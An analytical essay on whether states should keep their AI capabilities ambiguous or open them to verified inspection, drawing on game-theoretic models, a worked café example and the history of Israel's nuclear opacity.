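# Strategic Ambiguity and Verified Transparency about National AI Capabilities

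## What a state can hide, show or prove about its AI

Governments increasingly treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of national power, and those competing over it have to decide how much their rivals may learn about their progress. Strategists disagree about whether the competition is less dangerous when governments keep rivals uncertain or when they let them look. Much of the disagreement is about whether a state that does not know how far a rival has come will hold back or hurry.

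Some expect ambiguity about AI capabilities to make states hold back, because a state that may be facing a powerful opponent has reason to be careful, and a state whose rivals already treat it as possibly powerful has less need to become so. The usual example is Israel, which under its policy of opacity has never officially acknowledged the nuclear weapons that most governments believe it has. Others expect ambiguity to make states hurry. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers on the rivalry over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks at least as well as people. In one, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals causes more miscalculation than the rivals' actual strength does. Washington and Beijing seem to share some of that worry, since their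 new AI dialogue aims, in the words of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Both camps may be partly right. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, describes how a state that knows little about its rival may strike first out of fear, or grow complacent and miss a real threat, while a state that knows its rival well may become confident enough of victory to start a fight.

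### Four policies

Aldria and Corvia are two invented states. Aldria's best laboratory has built an AI system that can break into other countries' computer networks well enough to shut down a power grid. Corvia has no comparable system.

Aldria can choose secrecy, hiding both the system and the fact that it has something to hide. Corvia then acts as if no such system existed. Aldria keeps the advantage of surprise and can use the system if war comes, but the system gives Corvia no reason for caution because Corvia doesn't suspect it exists.

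Aldria can instead choose capability ambiguity, leaving rivals such as Corvia unsure what it can do. Officials neither confirm nor deny its capabilities, and the government turns inspectors away. Aldria hopes for "deterrence by doubt", the phrase *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) uses for the case in which an attacker holds back because the target might be armed. The policy works even without a weapon, at least for a while. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction in the late 1990s but refused to clear up the doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies. The policy requires Aldria to stay silent whether its capabilities are strong or weak. If it spoke up whenever it had something to show, rivals could infer from its silence at other times that it had nothing.

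Capability ambiguity differs from calculated ambiguity, in which a state's capabilities are known but it does not say how it would respond to an attack, as with the United States over Taiwan.

A third option is the unverified claim. If Aldria announces its system without proof, Corvia should give the announcement very little weight, because Aldria would like to be believed whether or not it is telling the truth. Such claims can understate or overstate a capability. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises the possibility that China would put out false information to look less advanced than it is and so escape sabotage. Companies looking for investors are tempted to exaggerate. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, advises a leading state not to oversell the military promise of AGI to an insecure rival, but concedes that the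 US government has little influence over this message compared with firms trying to raise money.

Finally, Aldria can choose verified transparency, which is disclosure that the rival can check without trusting the discloser. Corvian inspectors run their own tests on the system, using machines they have examined themselves. This is not yet fully possible for AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes the verification of claims about AI systems in its list of open research questions about how the United States could reassure its adversaries. Inspection detailed enough to reassure Corvia may also show it where Aldria is vulnerable, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off.

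Some proposals fall between ambiguity and verified transparency. Kreps would accept published test results, disclosures about models and estimates of how much computing a developer uses, without inspectors. This evidence varies in strength. Corvia has to trust a test score from Aldria's own laboratory, but it can observe the electricity consumption of a large data centre for itself. In practice states combine transparency and ambiguity, and Deep Cuts describes both as part of the deterrence strategy of nearly every state, nuclear or not.

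### What "national AI capability" covers

Unlike a missile, which is either in its silo or not, AI capability has several parts, and a state can be open about one while hiding another.

The most obvious part is the trained models themselves. Some are sold to the public. Others are internal models, which a developer uses but has not released, and outsiders may learn of them late or never. Even the owner may not know exactly what a model can do. Pruet and colleagues point out that recent models solve many problems only when they get enough computing power to reason at length, so a model that fails a test with little computing power may pass with more.

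Computing power is the second part. The same authors roughly estimate that the United States has more than five million specialised AI processors. They would also like governments to track two quantities. "National Inference Compute" would measure how fast a country can keep producing model output of a given quality. "Compute Mobilization Latency" would measure the time between a political decision to use the country's computing for a national purpose and the machines being ready. A country with a huge stock of processors spread among private companies could do badly on the second measure, which might matter more in a crisis.

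A state's AI capability also depends on skilled people, the methods they invent, and how its armed forces and intelligence services use AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the institution absorbs it. A rival that knew every detail of a country's best model would still not know how well that country's army could use it.

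Private firms hold much of a state's AI capability. US private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, while the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. This complicates all four policies. A government may not know what its own firms have. It cannot easily keep quiet about a system that a company is advertising, and it may have no legal right to open that company's laboratory to foreign inspectors.

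Contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether commercial development makes AI easier or harder to monitor. Kreps thinks that proprietary code, datasets and private computing clusters hide progress. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect breakthroughs to stay fairly visible because firms profit from publicity, but they add that visible civilian work can conceal military work. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) treats this concealment as a strategy. A programme that looks commercial can draw on foreign talent, data and chips that an openly military programme would lose, and rivals respond by trying to "unmask" it.

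### What a rival may be unsure about

Doubt about a rival's AI can mean at least six different things. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish hard information that inspectors can check, such as whether a weapon exists, from soft information that they cannot, such as a leader's intentions.

| Corvia's doubt | Corvia's question | Who has the answer | Can inspectors settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present capability | What can Aldria's best system do today? | The developer, mostly | In part, by testing the system |
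| Pace | How soon will it do much more? | Nobody for certain; the developer guesses best | Hardly |
| Computing stock | How many chips does Aldria have, and where? | Firms and the government | Largely |
| Reachability | Can anyone build the system that both sides fear? | Possibly nobody | No |
| Intentions | What would Aldria do with a lead? | Aldria's leaders | No |
| Likely response | What would Aldria do if Corvia attacked its laboratories? | Aldria's leaders, perhaps | No |

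An argument that holds for one row often fails for another. Doubt about Aldria's present capability can deter Corvia, because the dangerous system might already be running. But if Corvia doubts only how fast Aldria is progressing, ambiguity can provoke an attack. Aldria cannot retaliate this year with a system it may finish next year, so a Corvia that fears that system has a reason to strike now. Mueller identifies this kind of preventive attack, aimed at a rival's real or imagined progress, as the most relevant path from an AGI race to war.

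Computing stock is the easiest item on the list to count, but the count is a limited guide to a state's AI capabilities. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when the chips are for a nationwide cloud service. The opposite mistake, underestimating a rival, has already happened. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which it had built for considerably less than American developers were spending on comparable systems, in part through better algorithms. Senior officials from two US administrations professed surprise, and an accurate count of DeepSeek's chips would not have warned them.

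Reachability is unusual because no state can settle it by letting inspectors in. Pruet and colleagues report that reasonable experts still disagree about when the important breakthroughs will come and whether they are possible at all on the current path, so Corvian inspectors could learn at most that Aldria doesn't know either.

A state's intentions and likely response are soft information, which it can assert but not prove. Aldria could prove exactly what its system does and leave Corvia just as worried about how Aldria means to use it. Proof can even backfire. In the model of Baliga and Sjöström, a small country that reveals its weapons may look like the sort of regime that would share them with terrorists, and so provoke the attack it wanted to prevent. Doubt about a state's response can exist without any policy of ambiguity. Mueller suspects that neither the defender nor the attacker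 knows in advance at what point a limited attack on AI facilities would bring nuclear retaliation.

### Two cafés and a night crew

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain what follows. Suppose two cafés are preparing to open on the same square. Whichever opens first will win the season's regulars, worth 10,000 euros. A night crew speeds up the work and costs 3,000 euros. Both cafés have papered over their windows, so each owner has private information about how far her own building work has come, which the other cannot see. If one café is well ahead, it is the leader and the other is the laggard.

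Suppose first that the two are level and know it. If neither hires a night crew, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 5,000 on average. If only one hires, she opens first and clears 7,000 after paying the crew, and the other gets nothing. If both hire, the chances are even again and each clears 2,000 on average. Both hiring is an equilibrium, meaning that neither owner can gain by changing her choice alone, because an owner who sent her crew home would fall from 2,000 to nothing. Both would be better off if neither hired, but that is not an equilibrium, since either owner could then gain 2,000 by hiring.

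Now suppose one café is months ahead, too far for a night crew to change the result. An owner who knows this won't pay for a night crew, whether she is ahead or behind, and the leader still wins.

Suppose an owner knows that her rival is either level with her or months behind, but can't tell which. Hiring gains her 2,000 on average if the rival is level, whatever the rival does, and wastes 3,000 if the rival is far behind, so it pays to hire if she thinks the chance of a level rival is above 60 percent. An owner who puts it at 40 percent doesn't hire, but would if she saw that the café next door was nearly finished. An owner who puts it at 80 percent hires, even though her rival may be months behind. Doubt can therefore encourage or discourage hiring, depending on what each owner believed to begin with and how much each kind of mistake costs her. The exception is an owner who assumes the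 worst case, planning against the strongest rival that the evidence does not rule out. She hires even if a level rival is very unlikely.

The café example leaves out danger to the neighbours. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) includes it. In its model, states race for a technology that may cause a disaster for everyone, and each can go faster by spending less on safety. Here too, knowledge can help or harm. States that learn they are far apart compete less, but those that learn they are close cut safety drastically to win.

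### The restraint claim and the inflammation claim

The two camps' positions can now be set out as premises. The restraint claim runs like this:

1. Some states would attack or coerce a rival that they knew to be weak, and would leave a strong one alone.
2. If the rival neither confirms nor denies its strength, they cannot rule out that it is strong.
3. So they hold back.
4. A state that enjoys this protection has less reason to pay for real strength.
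5. So fewer states build dangerous systems, and everyone has less to fear.

Baliga and Sjöström show that strategic ambiguity can work for weapons. In their model, inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing, yet for some costs of arming, both the strong country and the weak one do better without inspections. Whether this carries over to AI depends heavily on what a possible AI system threatens and whether that threat would make an attacker hold back. Both are much less clear than for a possible bomb, which threatens a city in a way that every government understands.

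The inflammation claim starts from the same ignorance and goes the other way:

1. A state cannot see how far its rival has come.
2. Underestimating the rival could cost it the race and perhaps its security, while overestimating the rival costs only money and some caution.
3. So it makes the worst-case assumption.
4. It therefore speeds up, and hides more of what it does.
5. The rival sees the speed and the secrecy, and reasons in the same way.
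6. Verified transparency would remove the ignorance, and with it the reason to hurry.

Premise 5 describes a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, and they respond in kind. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a state that races may convince its opponent that racing is necessary, and so bring about the race it feared. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing tends to promote secrecy, which leads back to premise 1. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to take the atomic bomb seriously, expressed regret in 1947, saying he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

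Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. An overestimate leads only to extra spending and caution if the rival does not act on it, but AI Frontiers notes that a false alarm could also trigger sabotage and then retaliation. A government that took this risk seriously might be slower to assume the worst.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports Premise 6 with a formal model of two rivals deciding when to deploy an AGI that might be catastrophic. In the model, doubt about the other's progress pushes each towards early deployment. If reliable monitoring confirms that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can wait and work on safety. That result applies to a rival that is far behind. When two rivals are level, transparency gives both a reason to speed up, including one that had stayed calm while it could not see the other's progress.

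## Israel's policy of nuclear opacity

Most of the historical support for the restraint claim comes from Israel, which obtained nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. Israeli leaders improvised the policy of opacity over about a decade, largely to avoid a quarrel with the United States, and only later came to value it for its own sake. The Israeli historian Avner Cohen reconstructed this history in *Israel and the Bomb* (1998) and returned to it, much more critically, in *The Worst-Kept Secret* (2010).

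### Dimona and the American visits

David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, started the nuclear programme in the 1950s. Cohen (2008), in *Israel*, attributes the decision to the memory of the Holocaust, the lack of a formal alliance with any great power, and the fear that a coalition of Arab states would become too strong for Israel's conventional army. Israel also had a reason for caution, because it is so small that if its neighbours got the bomb too, it would be in much more danger than they were. Ben-Gurion funded the technology but avoided deciding what it was for. With French help, Israel built a reactor near Dimona in the Negev desert and a plant deep underground to extract weapons-grade plutonium.

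The United States did not want more countries to have the bomb, so it asked to see the reactor at Dimona. American scientists visited in May 1961 and concluded that the reactor was "of the scope and peaceful character previously described", according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US government records. *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem*, by Cohen and William Burr, describes that tour and another in 1962 as stage-managed. President John F. Kennedy grew suspicious, and in 1963 letters published by the Archive he demanded regular visits and warned that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about Dimona.

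Levi Eshkol, who succeeded Ben-Gurion that year, asked Kennedy not to share the visitors' findings with Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Kennedy agreed, but his reply, which appears in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, made an early argument for verified transparency. He thought it would be safer to settle fears that might lead others in the region to seek the bomb.

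*How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) recounts that the experts who visited in the mid-1960s came away reassured. Their findings would have given Nasser false comfort. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, made a better judgment after a private trip to Israel in January 1965, telling American diplomats that Israel was already building weapons. French officials did not publicly admit their part in the underground plant until 1986, according to the Jewish Virtual Library.

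The visits failed as verification because Israel decided what the visitors saw, and Washington did not push hard. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) show that the 1969 team could not make a full examination. Some of its members believed their own government would not back them if they asked pertinent questions.

### "Not the first to introduce"

Israel needed a way to answer questions about Dimona without confessing or lying outright. In April 1963 Kennedy pressed Shimon Peres, then deputy defence minister, who replied that Israel would not introduce nuclear weapons to the region and certainly would not be the first to do so. Peres apparently improvised this reply, although Ben-Gurion had used a similar formula the year before. Peres recalled in 1991 that he "did not want to lie to the President" but could not answer him straight either (*An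 Introduction to Non-introduction*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

Eshkol put Israel's pledge not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the region in writing in a memorandum of March 1965, in which the United States reaffirmed its concern for Israel's security. Israel left the word "introduce" vague. In *Crossing the Threshold*, Cohen interprets the pledge as ruling out, at the time, at least testing, possession and production. Eshkol told parliament in May 1966 that Israel had no atomic weapons.

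By November 1968 Israel's pledge not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East had narrowed. Paul Warnke, a senior Pentagon official, tried to get Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador in Washington, to agree that possessing a weapon counted as introducing it. Warnke had some leverage because Israel badly wanted American F-4 Phantom fighters. Rabin would promise only that Israel would not test a weapon or publicly declare one. Warnke summed up this position as "an unadvertised, untested nuclear device is not a nuclear weapon", and Rabin agreed. President Lyndon Johnson sold Israel the Phantoms anyway.

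Israel already had such devices. It could have carried out a full test in the second half of 1966, as every earlier nuclear power had done when it reached that stage, but Eshkol refused. "Do you think that the world would congratulate us for our achievement?" he used to ask. A test would have broken the pledge to Washington and might have led to war with Egypt, since Nasser had publicly threatened it early that year.

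Israeli generals worried more about an air raid on Dimona alone, which they thought the rest of the world might support. In May 1967, when Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, aircraft twice flew over the reactor. Cohen thinks Egypt may have been very close to bombing it before Nasser called off the attack. During the crisis, Israeli teams assembled working nuclear devices for the first time.

Both camps can find support in this episode. Like Aldria's unfinished system, a suspected weapon can attract an attack before it can deter one. But Israel was also reacting to its own doubts about its rivals' plans, and it crossed the nuclear threshold partly on a worst-case assumption. According to *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* (2008), Israeli technologists seem to have expected a joint Soviet-Arab attack on the reactor, although the Soviet Union did not intend to bomb it.

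### The understanding of 1969 and Vanunu's disclosures

Richard Nixon's administration reopened the question in 1969. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to pressure Israel. Kissinger, by now Nixon's national security adviser, thought secrecy would be an acceptable minimum. According to the National Security Archive, he wrote on a draft memo to Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Nixon declined to use the Phantom deliveries as leverage.

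On 26 September 1969 Nixon met Golda Meir, Eshkol's successor, at the White House. No record of the conversation has become public, but later documents suggest Meir promised that Israel would not test a nuclear weapon, declare that it had one, or otherwise make its capability visible. The White House then stopped pressing Israel to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. It also ended the visits to Dimona, which had been a weak form of inspection, apparently without telling its own diplomats. One of them was still trying to schedule the next visit in June 1970.

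In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave details of the programme to the London *Sunday Times*. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison. His disclosures suggested an arsenal of 100 to 200 warheads, larger and more advanced than most people had supposed, but they hardly changed the policy. Cohen reports that Norway's was the only Western government to make an issue of them, because Norway had once supplied Israel with heavy water, and that even the official Arab response was restrained.

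Few people since then have doubted that Israel has the bomb. The estimates of its arsenal that Cohen collected run from 60 to more than 400 weapons, according to *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity*, Ramberg's review of *The Worst-Kept Secret*. Opacity hides the size of the arsenal and the plans for its use, but not its existence. Israel is weaker evidence for deterrence by doubt than its reputation suggests, since enemies who hold back from attacking it do so mostly because they are sure the weapons exist.

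### What each party gained

Israel got a deterrent without most of the usual penalties. Its scientists worked with little interference because outsiders knew too little to raise specific objections, and the United States gave it diplomatic cover at the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. An article published by INSS, Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls the policy a "diplomatic fiction" that still contributes to deterrence.

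Silence also made the deterrent harder to use. In the 1960s, Israeli strategists asked how a state could deter with a bomb it could never admit to having. They identified four events that might justify nuclear use: an Arab army breaking into populated areas, the destruction of the Israeli air force, devastating attacks on cities from the air or with chemical or biological weapons, and a nuclear attack. Because Israel could not credibly go straight from silence to a nuclear strike, its doctrine called for a demonstration first. Cohen concludes that potential enemies find the bomb credible only as protection against the destruction of the state.

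Opacity spared Arab governments from having to respond to Israel's arsenal. Had Israel announced it, their citizens could have demanded that they build a bomb, find a nuclear protector or explain why they had done neither. In Publishers Weekly's summary, the Israeli political scientist Shlomo Aronson argues that Ben-Gurion wanted the bomb so that Arabs could reconcile themselves to coexistence "without losing face". The evidence that opacity helped Arab governments is thinner than the evidence for its other benefits, because much of it consists of Arab silence, which could also reflect weakness or other priorities.

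Washington avoided openly breaching its own non-proliferation policy. Kissinger was content with a private assurance that Israel was a "non-nuclear weapons State", which would let the administration record that it had asked and received an answer. To maintain this fiction, the State Department refused in 1975 to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced. Officials feared that such a statement, if it leaked, "would have the effect of fact".

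### Did opacity prevent an arms race?

In the 1960s, Israeli opponents of the country's nuclear programme expected it to start a nuclear arms race in the Middle East. Israel is still the only state in the region with nuclear weapons, and defenders of opacity give the policy some of the credit.

Egypt is the best example for those who argue that Israel's opacity restrained Arab proliferation. It had a nuclear programme in the 1960s and lost heavily to Israel in 1967, but it never built a bomb, and it made peace a decade later. *Israel's Nuclear Dilemma* (Evron, 2012) examines why the major Arab states other than Iraq chose not to develop nuclear weapons. Evron thinks that Israel's undeclared "bomb in the basement" impeded Arab efforts to get one, and that an open declaration would probably have set off widespread proliferation.

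Egypt may have had other reasons for restraint. Cohen attributes the failure of its nuclear programme to a mixture of luck and policy, and Evron argues that Israel's weapons had little influence on Arab military policy, except in Iraq. This is in tension with the credit Evron gives to opacity, because if Arab planners paid little attention to Israel's bomb, their failure to build one may have had little to do with whether Israel admitted having it.

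Accounts differ on whether Israel's nuclear weapons deterred anyone in the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked by surprise. Arnan Azaryahu, an Israeli political insider, thought they had not. In a 1995 interview published by INSS (2022), he recalled that the Arabs "were sure that we had nuclear weapons, and they went to war". But Egypt and Syria meant only to recover land they had lost in 1967, and Dawn's *Israel in no mood to give up N-monopoly* reports one explanation for these limited aims, that they feared nuclear retaliation if the fighting reached Israel proper. Both views are consistent with nuclear weapons deterring attacks that threaten Israel's existence but little else.

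The bomb may have had more effect on the United States, Israel's patron. Ramberg reports that Israel put nuclear-capable missiles on alert in response to an alert of Soviet Scud missiles in Egypt, and that this frightened the United States into flying conventional arms to Israel. It is uncertain how far Israel intended its alert as a signal. CNA (2013), an American research organisation, investigated the alleged alert and calls it a long-standing rumour. If Ramberg's account is right, misjudgement again played a part, since *Multipolar Nuclear Dynamics in the Middle East* concludes that Israel overestimated the threat of Soviet nuclear warheads for the Scuds.

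Several of Israel's neighbours tried to get the bomb, which is the strongest evidence against the claim that opacity restrained the region. Iraq tried in the 1970s and 1980s, Libya tried in the 1990s, and Syria had a suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. NTI's *Israel Nuclear Overview* records that Israel had also bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981. Israel kept its nuclear monopoly partly by force, so ambiguity alone can hardly explain why its rivals have not acquired nuclear weapons.

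Whether Israel's arsenal caused these programmes is harder to establish. *Unraveling the Myth of Opacity*, an article in a university journal, argues that the arsenal gave Saddam Hussein a strong incentive to seek the bomb and led directly to the spread of chemical weapons in Egypt, Syria and Iraq. An incentive is plausible, but Iraq had other reasons to want such weapons, including its long war with Iran in the 1980s.

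The political scientist Zeev Maoz makes the broadest scholarly case against the policy in *The Mixed Blessing of Israel's Nuclear Policy* (2003). He attributes the absence of an all-out Arab attack to Israel's conventional strength and its growing willingness to negotiate after 1973. He argues that nuclear ambiguity accelerated the conventional arms race and started a nonconventional one, and he wants Israel to give up its weapons and join a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone. Louis René Beres objected in The Jewish Press (2004) that Maoz ignored continuing Arab calls for Israel's destruction and Iran's pursuit of nuclear weapons while a member of the NPT.

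Maoz asks whether the region would be calmer if Israel had no bomb, while Evron and Ramberg, who defend opacity, mostly ask whether it would be calmer if Israel had announced the bomb it has. It is possible both that the bomb encouraged Iraq to arm and that announcing it would have encouraged more states to do so. The defenders have the stronger case on their own question, but that doesn't answer Maoz's. They also cannot prove what would have happened after an announcement. Cohen calls the record mixed and thinks opacity was probably a moderating force, though not strong enough to stop hostile programmes.

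### Secrecy at home and the letter of May 2026

In *The Worst-Kept Secret*, Cohen's main objection to opacity is that it harms Israeli democracy. Military censors forbid Israeli journalists to state as fact that the country has nuclear weapons, so journalists attribute such claims to "foreign sources". Parliament never reviews the programme. The government does not disclose who controls the weapons or what prevents an unauthorised launch. Cohen thinks this secrecy encourages groupthink and shuts out independent experts, in a country whose leaders have made serious military mistakes, including in 1973.

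Cohen acknowledges that Israelis overwhelmingly support the policy, but their support is weak evidence that it is wise, because they cannot freely debate it. Ramberg replies that an elected prime minister is in charge and that disclosure would be more dangerous than secrecy, which has done limited harm. He also points out that Cohen hesitates over the remedy. Cohen wants legislation to define the powers of Israel's nuclear agency and provide for parliamentary oversight, but concedes that the legislation need not formally end opacity. He still considers the policy obsolete, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Israel's Nuclear Ambiguity* summarises his conclusion that open acknowledgement will eventually have to replace it.

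On 4 May 2026, during a war with Iran, 30 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Joaquin Castro of Texas, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio about Israel's nuclear weapons programme. They asked for information about it and wanted the United States to discuss it as openly as it does other countries' programmes. They argued that Congress could not do its job without knowing the nuclear balance in the Middle East and the risk of escalation. Cohen described the letter as something "people had not dared to do before".

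Brian McDonald, a critic of the letter, warned that a formal American finding that Israel has nuclear weapons would trigger laws cutting off nearly all US aid, worth about $3.8 billion a year. The State Department replied on 1 June that it does not comment on such matters and referred Castro to the Israeli government. At a hearing two days later, Rubio told Castro that most of the world assesses that Israel has nuclear weapons, but called official silence a "feature of our foreign policy" and offered to discuss the question in a classified setting. The letter showed that members of Congress would challenge the policy in public, but the executive branch kept to it.

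Some supporters of a strong Israeli deterrent want Israel to disclose more about its nuclear forces. *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence*, a June 2026 opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, recommends "selective" disclosure so that adversaries recognise that these forces could survive a first strike and penetrate enemy defences. Deterrence can weaken if adversaries are unsure whether the weapons would work in a war, even when everyone believes they exist.

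### What held the policy up

Opacity lasted because of circumstances that Israel only partly controlled. The most important was the support of a powerful patron, the United States, which agreed not to press Israel about its nuclear weapons, protected it in international bodies and influenced how other Western governments treated it. The United States and China are near-equal AI powers, and neither has a stronger state that could do the same for it.

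Israel was also the only nuclear-armed state in its region, so it faced no Arab or Iranian nuclear force that would have required it to reveal its own. Cohen judged in 2008 that an Iranian test would almost certainly lead Israel to test as well. Israel and the United States have since attacked Iran's nuclear programme in the wars of 2025 and 2026. Two near-equal AI powers cannot meet this condition, because each has a rival with comparable systems.

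Israel could stay silent about its nuclear weapons because it kept them for the last resort. It equipped its army with conventional weapons and apparently kept its nuclear arsenal fairly small. No one has proved that it ever carried out a test, although an unexplained flash over the South Atlantic in 1979 has raised suspicions. AI powers mostly don't hold AI in reserve, since their companies sell it and their armed forces use it in peacetime, although a government could reserve one particular system.

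Finally, Arab governments did not have to tell their citizens officially that Israel had the bomb, so they could avoid public demand to match it. This condition might partly hold for the United States and China. Beijing can limit what its public hears about American AI systems, but American companies, journalists and politicians argue openly about China's.

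## Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Israel kept silent about weapons it had, but a state with none might also gain from keeping others guessing, and might then decide that it does not need to build any. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model this possibility. The NPT requires inspections, which governments expect to build trust, but Baliga and Sjöström show that inspections can instead give a weak state a reason to arm.

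### How the model works

A big power with advanced weapons faces a small state that starts with none. Events run in this order:

1. The big power's leader sends a message, tough or conciliatory. It costs him nothing and doesn't bind him, so economists call it "cheap talk".
2. The small state's leader decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, and the big power sees neither the decision nor the result.
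3. The small state, now knowing whether it has weapons, admits or refuses inspectors, who never make mistakes.
4. The big power attacks or holds back.

Each leader also knows something about himself that the other does not. The big power's leader knows what he would gain by attacking the small state if it is unarmed, written *a*. A dove's *a* is negative, so he never wants to attack an unarmed state. A hawk has so much to gain that he attacks even if the small state is armed. An opportunist attacks only if it is unarmed. If fighting an armed state lowers the leader's payoff by *c* and living beside one lowers it by *d*, he gets *a* − *c* by attacking it and −*d* by leaving it alone, so the opportunists are the leaders whose *a* lies between 0 and *c* − *d*.

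The small state's leader is either normal or "crazy", as the model labels it. A crazy leader is rational, but he values weapons more than a normal leader does and might share them with terrorists. The big power would rather fight him than let him keep weapons, because they would do it so much harm. The leader's type is soft information, so inspectors cannot verify it.

A big power cannot promise to spare a state that inspectors find unarmed. Once it learns that the state has no weapons, an opportunistic power can expect to attack with few losses. A small state that expects inspectors therefore has a strong reason to get weapons before they arrive. If the big power forgoes inspections, it lacks the knowledge that would tempt it to attack, and the small state can feel somewhat safer without weapons.

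### The three equilibria

In the equilibrium with full disclosure, the small state always invests. If it succeeds, it admits the inspectors, and if it fails, it refuses them, which reveals the failure. Hawks attack in either case, and opportunists attack if the investment failed.

With full ambiguity, the small state never admits inspectors, and opportunists have to guess whether it has weapons. It cannot save its money and rely on their doubt, because if it never invested, the big power would work this out and the doubt would disappear. If the small state always invested, so many opportunists would hold back that the expense would no longer be worthwhile. In equilibrium, it invests with a probability between these extremes that leaves it indifferent between investing and not. Few real leaders decide by lottery, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that the same pattern arises if only the small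 state knows what a weapons programme would cost it. It then invests when the cost is low, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

In the mixed inspections equilibrium, the small state's response depends on the opening message. Opportunists who stand to gain only moderately from an attack send the tough message, which amounts to demanding inspections, because they would act on the result. The small state then invests in weapons and reveals any it obtains. Doves and hawks already know what they will do and only want the small state to stay unarmed, so they send the conciliatory message. The small state then invests less often and reveals nothing. This equilibrium requires hawks to be rare enough relative to doves. Otherwise the small state suspects that a conciliatory message comes from a hawk and arms anyway.

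When inspections cost next to nothing, every other equilibrium of the model has nearly the same results as one of these three.

Under full ambiguity, even a normal leader who has weapons keeps quiet about them, because the big power would take a sudden disclosure as a sign that he was crazy. Baliga and Sjöström justify this inference by arguing that a crazy leader values his weapons more in peacetime, so he gains more from a disclosure that prevents a war. The result holds only if the big power fears armed crazy leaders more than it fears fighting them. Otherwise, armed states would show their weapons, and silence would reveal that a state was unarmed.

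### A worked example

Suppose the big power's leader is a dove with probability 0.5, an opportunist with probability 0.4 and a hawk with probability 0.1. The opportunists' gains from attack are spread evenly between 0 and *c*. The small state loses 10 if it is attacked, and weapons let it recover 4 of that. Investing costs 0.96 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Crazy leaders are too rare to affect the arithmetic. A normal leader's weapons do the big power almost no harm unless it attacks, so *d* is close to 0.

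Under full disclosure, the small state invests in weapons. With probability 0.8 it gets them, and then only hawks attack, for an average loss of 0.6. With probability 0.2 it fails, and both hawks and opportunists attack, for an average loss of 5. Including the 0.96 cost of investing, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.96 = 2.44. Without investing it would lose 5 on average, so it is better off investing.

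Under full ambiguity, the small state invests with probability *x*, so it is armed with probability 0.8*x*. An opportunist attacks if his gain exceeds the expected cost, 0.8*xc*, so the chance of an attack is 0.1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8*x*), or 0.5 − 0.32*x*. Investing costs 0.96 and saves an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 if an attack comes, so the small state is indifferent when the chance of an attack is 0.3. Then *x* is 0.625, and the small state is armed half the time. It loses 3 on average whether it invests or not.

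An armed state would not gain by ending its silence. The big power would think the state was crazy, and both opportunist and hawkish big powers would attack. This would raise the chance of an attack from 0.3 to at least 0.5.

The same numbers also allow a mixed inspections equilibrium, in which opportunists with gains below about 0.71*c* demand inspections.

| | Full disclosure | Full ambiguity | Mixed inspections |
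|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the small state invests | 1 | 0.625 | 0.80 |
| Chance that it has weapons | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Chance of an attack | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Chance of an attack on an armed state | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Small state's average payoff | −2.44 | −3.00 | −2.99 |
| Big power's average gain over full disclosure | 0 | 0.040*c* | 0.036*c* |

The example meets the model's conditions, provided that at least 0.37 of the 0.5 probability assigned to doves belongs to leaders who would not attack even an armed crazy state. Otherwise, it would violate the model's assumption that a normal state would want weapons even if only crazy leaders were expected to have them.

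Ambiguity makes the small state less likely to have weapons and more likely to be attacked. The big power gains on average. Its hawks gain 0.3*c*, because they attack either way and meet an armed opponent less often under ambiguity. Opportunists whose gain from attacking is below 0.625*c*, a quarter of all possible leaders, would prefer inspections. They would prefer ambiguity if a normal leader's weapons were a greater threat in peacetime. Every type of leader would prefer ambiguity if *d* were more than a quarter of *c* and the opportunists' gains were spread evenly up to *c* − *d*.

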